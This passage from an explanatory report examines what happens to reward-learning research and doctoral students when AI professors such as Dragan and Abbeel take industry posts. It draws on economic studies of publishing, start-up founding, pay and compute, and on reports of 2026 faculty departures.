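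His research does continue reward learning at Berkeley in a new form. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), one of his publications, examines the reward models that developers use in RLHF. The researchers had these models score every entry in their vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt, then looked at which words scored highest and lowest. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A reward model's values therefore depend on the language model it was built from as well as the human preferences it was trained on.

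The title of another paper on Christian's list, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, bears on Laidlaw's proposal. If post-training makes chatbots less like people, it also makes them worse stand-ins for the user in a conversational assistance game.

### Four research agendas

The table lists the best-documented people working on each research agenda. Several appear in more than one row, and Dragan, Abbeel and Sadigh still hold university posts as well as company posts.

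| Agenda | Took company posts | Mainly in universities | Does university work continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Dragan and Shah (Google DeepMind), Abbeel (Amazon) | Russell (Berkeley), Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Fisac (Princeton) | Yes, with two theoretical papers in July 2026, though real uses remain distant |
| Inverse reward design | Dragan (Google DeepMind), Abbeel (Amazon), Milli (Meta) | Russell (Berkeley), Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Unclear; two extensions appeared in 2018 |
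| Preference change | Carroll (OpenAI), Dragan (Google DeepMind) | Russell (Berkeley), Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | In part; the 2026 Berkeley theory covers changing wishes, but its guarantees exclude wishes that respond to the assistant |
| Reward learning for robots | Dragan and Sadigh (Google DeepMind), Abbeel (Amazon) | Fisac (Princeton), Bobu (MIT), Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon), Biyik (Southern California) | Yes at Princeton; Sadigh's Stanford group has turned largely to robot data |

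## What departures do to students and to published research

No known study measures what happens to students or published research when reward-learning researchers join companies. Economists have studied these effects for AI researchers in general, but with records that end before ChatGPT's release. The evidence on departures since then is mostly journalism.

### Publishing after a move to industry

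Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They matched the authors listed in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, to Census Bureau records of each person's employer and earnings. The employment records let them follow researchers who had stopped publishing, which is not possible with papers alone, but the matching worked for only 63 per cent of the pairings between a paper and an author.

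To isolate the effect of leaving, the economists compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Because both groups changed jobs, the comparison removes whatever distinguishes job changers from people who stay. The economists studied moves made between 2004 and 2018, looking at the three years before and after each one.

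Three years after the move, researchers who joined companies were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year relative to those who had changed universities. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, but from a low base, since the share of people with any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to the same comparison group.

The 65 per cent figure depends partly on how the comparison group's output changed. People sometimes change universities to get more time for research. Suppose their output rose from three papers a year to four, while the output of people who joined companies fell from three to 1.4. The method would still give a fall of 65 per cent, although the output of those who joined companies had fallen by 53 per cent.

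It is also hard to say how much of the fall in output the move itself caused. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' output was diverging before the move, which counts against the idea that people leave because their research has already declined. But some people may take a company job because they no longer want to write papers, and they might have published less at a university too. The comparison cannot separate them from people who wanted to keep publishing but whose employer did not allow it.

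For reward learning, the average could be wrong in either direction. Dragan, Shah and Carroll have all published safety research from inside companies, but they are easy to find because they publish. A colleague who joined a company and published nothing afterwards would leave little public trace. A move today may also reduce a researcher's publications more than one in 2010 did. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022, but developers of closed models now disclose much less about their post-training.

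A count of papers also doesn't measure how useful each one is. Meta could train Llama 3 with DPO because three students had published the method for anyone to use. A patent makes a method public too, but its owner can stop others from using it, and a training method kept secret appears in neither papers nor patents. If a company had invented DPO and kept it secret, the count would have been only one paper lower, but many groups would have lacked a way to train models on preferences with little compute.

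### Students whose professors left

The best-known study of how these departures affect students is Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Journal of Finance, 2024). They found that after AI professors left a university, its students founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The details and figures that follow are from the July 2022 manuscript, whose main conclusions match the published abstract.

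Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for professors of AI at North American universities and found 211 who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 141 gave up their university posts and 70 kept them. The yearly number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Berkeley was among the three universities that lost the most. The LinkedIn sample included an average of 71 per cent of the AI professors at four universities that Gofman and Jin checked in detail, so they probably missed some departures.

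For each university and year, they divided the number of AI professors who left by the number it had, then averaged the result over several years. A department with seven AI professors that lost one in a three-year period would have an average loss of just under 5 per cent a year. They then estimated

log(1 + founders) = university effect + year effect + β × departures + γ × department ranking

Founders are the students graduating in a given year who later started an AI company. The university effect accounts for universities that always produce more founders, such as those near Silicon Valley, and the year effect accounts for national booms. β measures whether a university that lost an unusually large share of its AI professors later produced fewer founders than expected from its own record.

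When tenured professors left, fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI start-ups, and those who did raised less early funding. A one-standard-deviation increase in these departures (a typical difference between one case and another) went with nearly 5 per cent fewer founders and 20 per cent less early funding, or $1.66 million per start-up. More recent departures had no significant effect, and neither did those of untenured professors. The average university in the sample produced only two AI founders every three years, so a 5 per cent fall there amounts to about one founder in thirty years.

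Gofman and Jin think the students missed out on knowledge they would have gained from the professors. The timing fits, because most students who graduated four to six years after a departure enrolled after the professor had left. The effect is largest for doctoral students, according to *The AI brain drain*, Simon Business School's summary of the research.

They tested other explanations. A slump in the local economy would mostly hurt start-ups in the same city, but the 87 per cent of founders who had set up elsewhere were affected more than the rest. General trouble at a university should also reduce its other information technology start-ups, but those did not decline. Departing professors might have hired away the best students, but then the effect should have been strongest among students they had taught.

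These tests do not rule out one other explanation, which is that a university neglects AI in particular, by letting its computers age and cancelling courses. Its AI professors may leave because of this, and its students would learn less AI even if the professors stayed. The university effect removes only what stays constant over time, and the test using other technology start-ups would miss the neglect because those start-ups would not be affected. The department's ranking might reflect some of the neglect, but probably not all of it.

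A larger difficulty for reward learning is that Gofman and Jin counted start-ups and did not track research careers. Their data would not distinguish Hadfield-Menell at MIT or Milli at Meta from someone who gave up AI altogether, because none of the three founded a start-up. Start-ups could even fall while research grows, if would-be founders became scientists instead. Their main measure also counts a professor who takes a part-time company post the same as one who resigns, so it cannot show whether Sadigh's arrangement is better for students than Dragan's leave.

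The timing may still be a useful guide. If the same delay applied to Dragan's 2024 appointment, the Berkeley students most affected would be those graduating between 2028 and 2030, so nobody could measure the effect yet.

### The departures of 2026

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that universities were losing AI professors faster in 2026. Zhang (张) summarised the publication's July report in the Chinese article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave.

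The Atlantic roughly counted more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿). This count is not directly comparable with Gofman and Jin's 211, because they counted departures over fifteen years, to companies of every kind, and only among professors who worked on AI. The AI companies now also recruit physicists, philosophers and economists.

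In July, Tiku described several such hires in The Washington Post. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Three economists who study AI's effects on work had joined Google and Anthropic since May. All four are on leave from their universities.

Pay is one reason for leaving. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001. The top 1 per cent in universities earned $392,000, up from $301,000. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised stock options. The gap in average pay is far smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. These gaps are partly due to the university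 averages including doctoral students.

Since then, the top offers have grown much larger. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Schneier cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. A source told Axios for *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern that new recruits come for the money rather than the mission. Some researchers also fear that their skills will earn them less once AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, which gives them a reason to accept an offer now.

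Computing power may matter as much to people who study language models. According to ifanr, university laboratories built about 65 per cent of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s, and less than 10 per cent in the 2020s. Schneier reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. ifanr also reports that when Dragan, a prominent reward-learning researcher, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research at the frontier requires. If that report is correct, she left largely for resources that a university could not supply.

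### How a departure can reach students

A professor who is away may admit fewer doctoral students, or none. Gofman and Jin tested whether departures also lead the best applicants to choose other universities. They counted the winners of prestigious AI fellowships among each university's new doctoral students and found no evidence that departures reduced that number. But their count covers whole universities. If a fellowship winner who had hoped to study assistance games with Dragan came to Berkeley anyway and worked on computer vision in another laboratory, the count would stay the same even though reward learning had lost a student.

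Students already enrolled may get less supervision. Gofman and Jin found no significant effect on those who graduated within three years of a departure, but a student can finish a doctorate and found a company without much help. The evidence from reward learning is anecdotal. For example, Dragan's small part in Carroll's chatbot experiment is weak evidence of how much time her other students get.

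A professor's leave may harm a research group more than a resignation would. When a professor resigns, the department can hire a successor, who might work on the same subject and take over the students. The department can't do this while the professor is on leave, so if the professor resigns after two years of leave, the students will have spent much of their doctorates without a full-time supervisor. This is an inference from how leave works, and neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Gofman and Jin tested it.

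The effect on funding is less certain still. Doctoral students in computer science often depend on their supervisor's grants, and a supervisor who works elsewhere may stop applying for new ones. But the company may pay for some of the students' research. Neither group of economists measured grants, so there is no good evidence on whether company money makes up for any lost grants.

The evidence on what students choose to study is mostly testimony. Casper said that hopes of a job at Anthropic narrow what people in his old MIT building work on, but the supervisors of those students may never have left. Departures could narrow students' choices further by removing the people who teach less commercial subjects. Zhang describes this risk for openly available models. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and Jain had studied reinforcement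 learning for small open models. Koyejo and Jain, both professors, now work for companies, and it was unclear in July whether Koyejo would continue teaching. Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that losing such people to developers of closed models would weaken Western open models against Chinese ones.

A supervisor at a company might, on the other hand, get students access to better models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) say that the companies' staff use models months ahead of anything the public can try, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. A student who studies how people supervise AI agents would learn a lot from such a system. But students can sometimes use a company's models for free without a supervisor there, as Carroll's group did, though those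 models were not necessarily the newest.

The most data are available on graduates' jobs, where the shift towards companies came too early for the recent departures to explain it. In 2011, new doctoral graduates in AI were about equally likely to go to companies (40.9 per cent) and to universities (41.6 per cent). By 2022, two years before Dragan and Abbeel took their current company posts, 70.7 per cent went to companies and 20 per cent to universities, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by ifanr. The scarcity of new professors among the recent alumni of CHAI and of Finn's laboratory therefore looks like part of a general trend, which their supervisors' second jobs may have reinforced but did not start.

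### What students gain, and whether professors come back

Many students benefit from these changes. A graduate who joins OpenAI earns more than a new professor and can test ideas on systems that no university could build. A supervisor who works there can explain what the company looks for and introduce students to future colleagues. A graduate's move to industry mainly hurts other people, who lose the papers the graduate would have written and the students the graduate would have taught.

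Companies also publish some of the research that former academics do for them. Farquhar and colleagues' paper on MONA and the deployment simulation study that Carroll worked on both give methods and results, including results that did not favour the method. But outsiders cannot know what the companies held back. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, and the papers were not about training methods. Still, his complaint is more credible because he has some reason to be on good terms with the industry.

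Part-time posts could give students the benefits with fewer of the losses. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI researchers working mainly at universities who also had a second job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021. The true share is probably higher, because their records miss most consulting. The trend since then is less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could continue teaching and training doctoral students. Some professors told the magazine that such arrangements were as common as ever, while Bari, of New York University, said that competition for talent had made them rarer.

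Leave does the least damage if the professor returns with knowledge that students could not have got otherwise. Gonzalez told The Information that academics would ideally gain experience in industry and bring it back to the classroom. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because it is hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with students who have very little equipment.

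The employment records partly support him. About 70 per cent of the AI researchers who left universities were still in industry five years later, so at most about 30 per cent had gone back. But that group included people who had just finished doctorates or temporary contracts. Professors on leave, unlike them, have a post to return to, so they ought to be more likely to go back.

Reward learning has at least one example of a return to academia, though a complicated one. Abbeel left OpenAI in 2017 and later supervised Watkins at Berkeley, but he had co-founded Covariant in the meantime, so he had not left industry. Fisac and Bobu also moved from companies to universities, but both were at the start of their careers and had no professorship to leave. Dragan is still on leave, as far as public profiles show, and whether she returns will matter to Berkeley's next reward-learning students.
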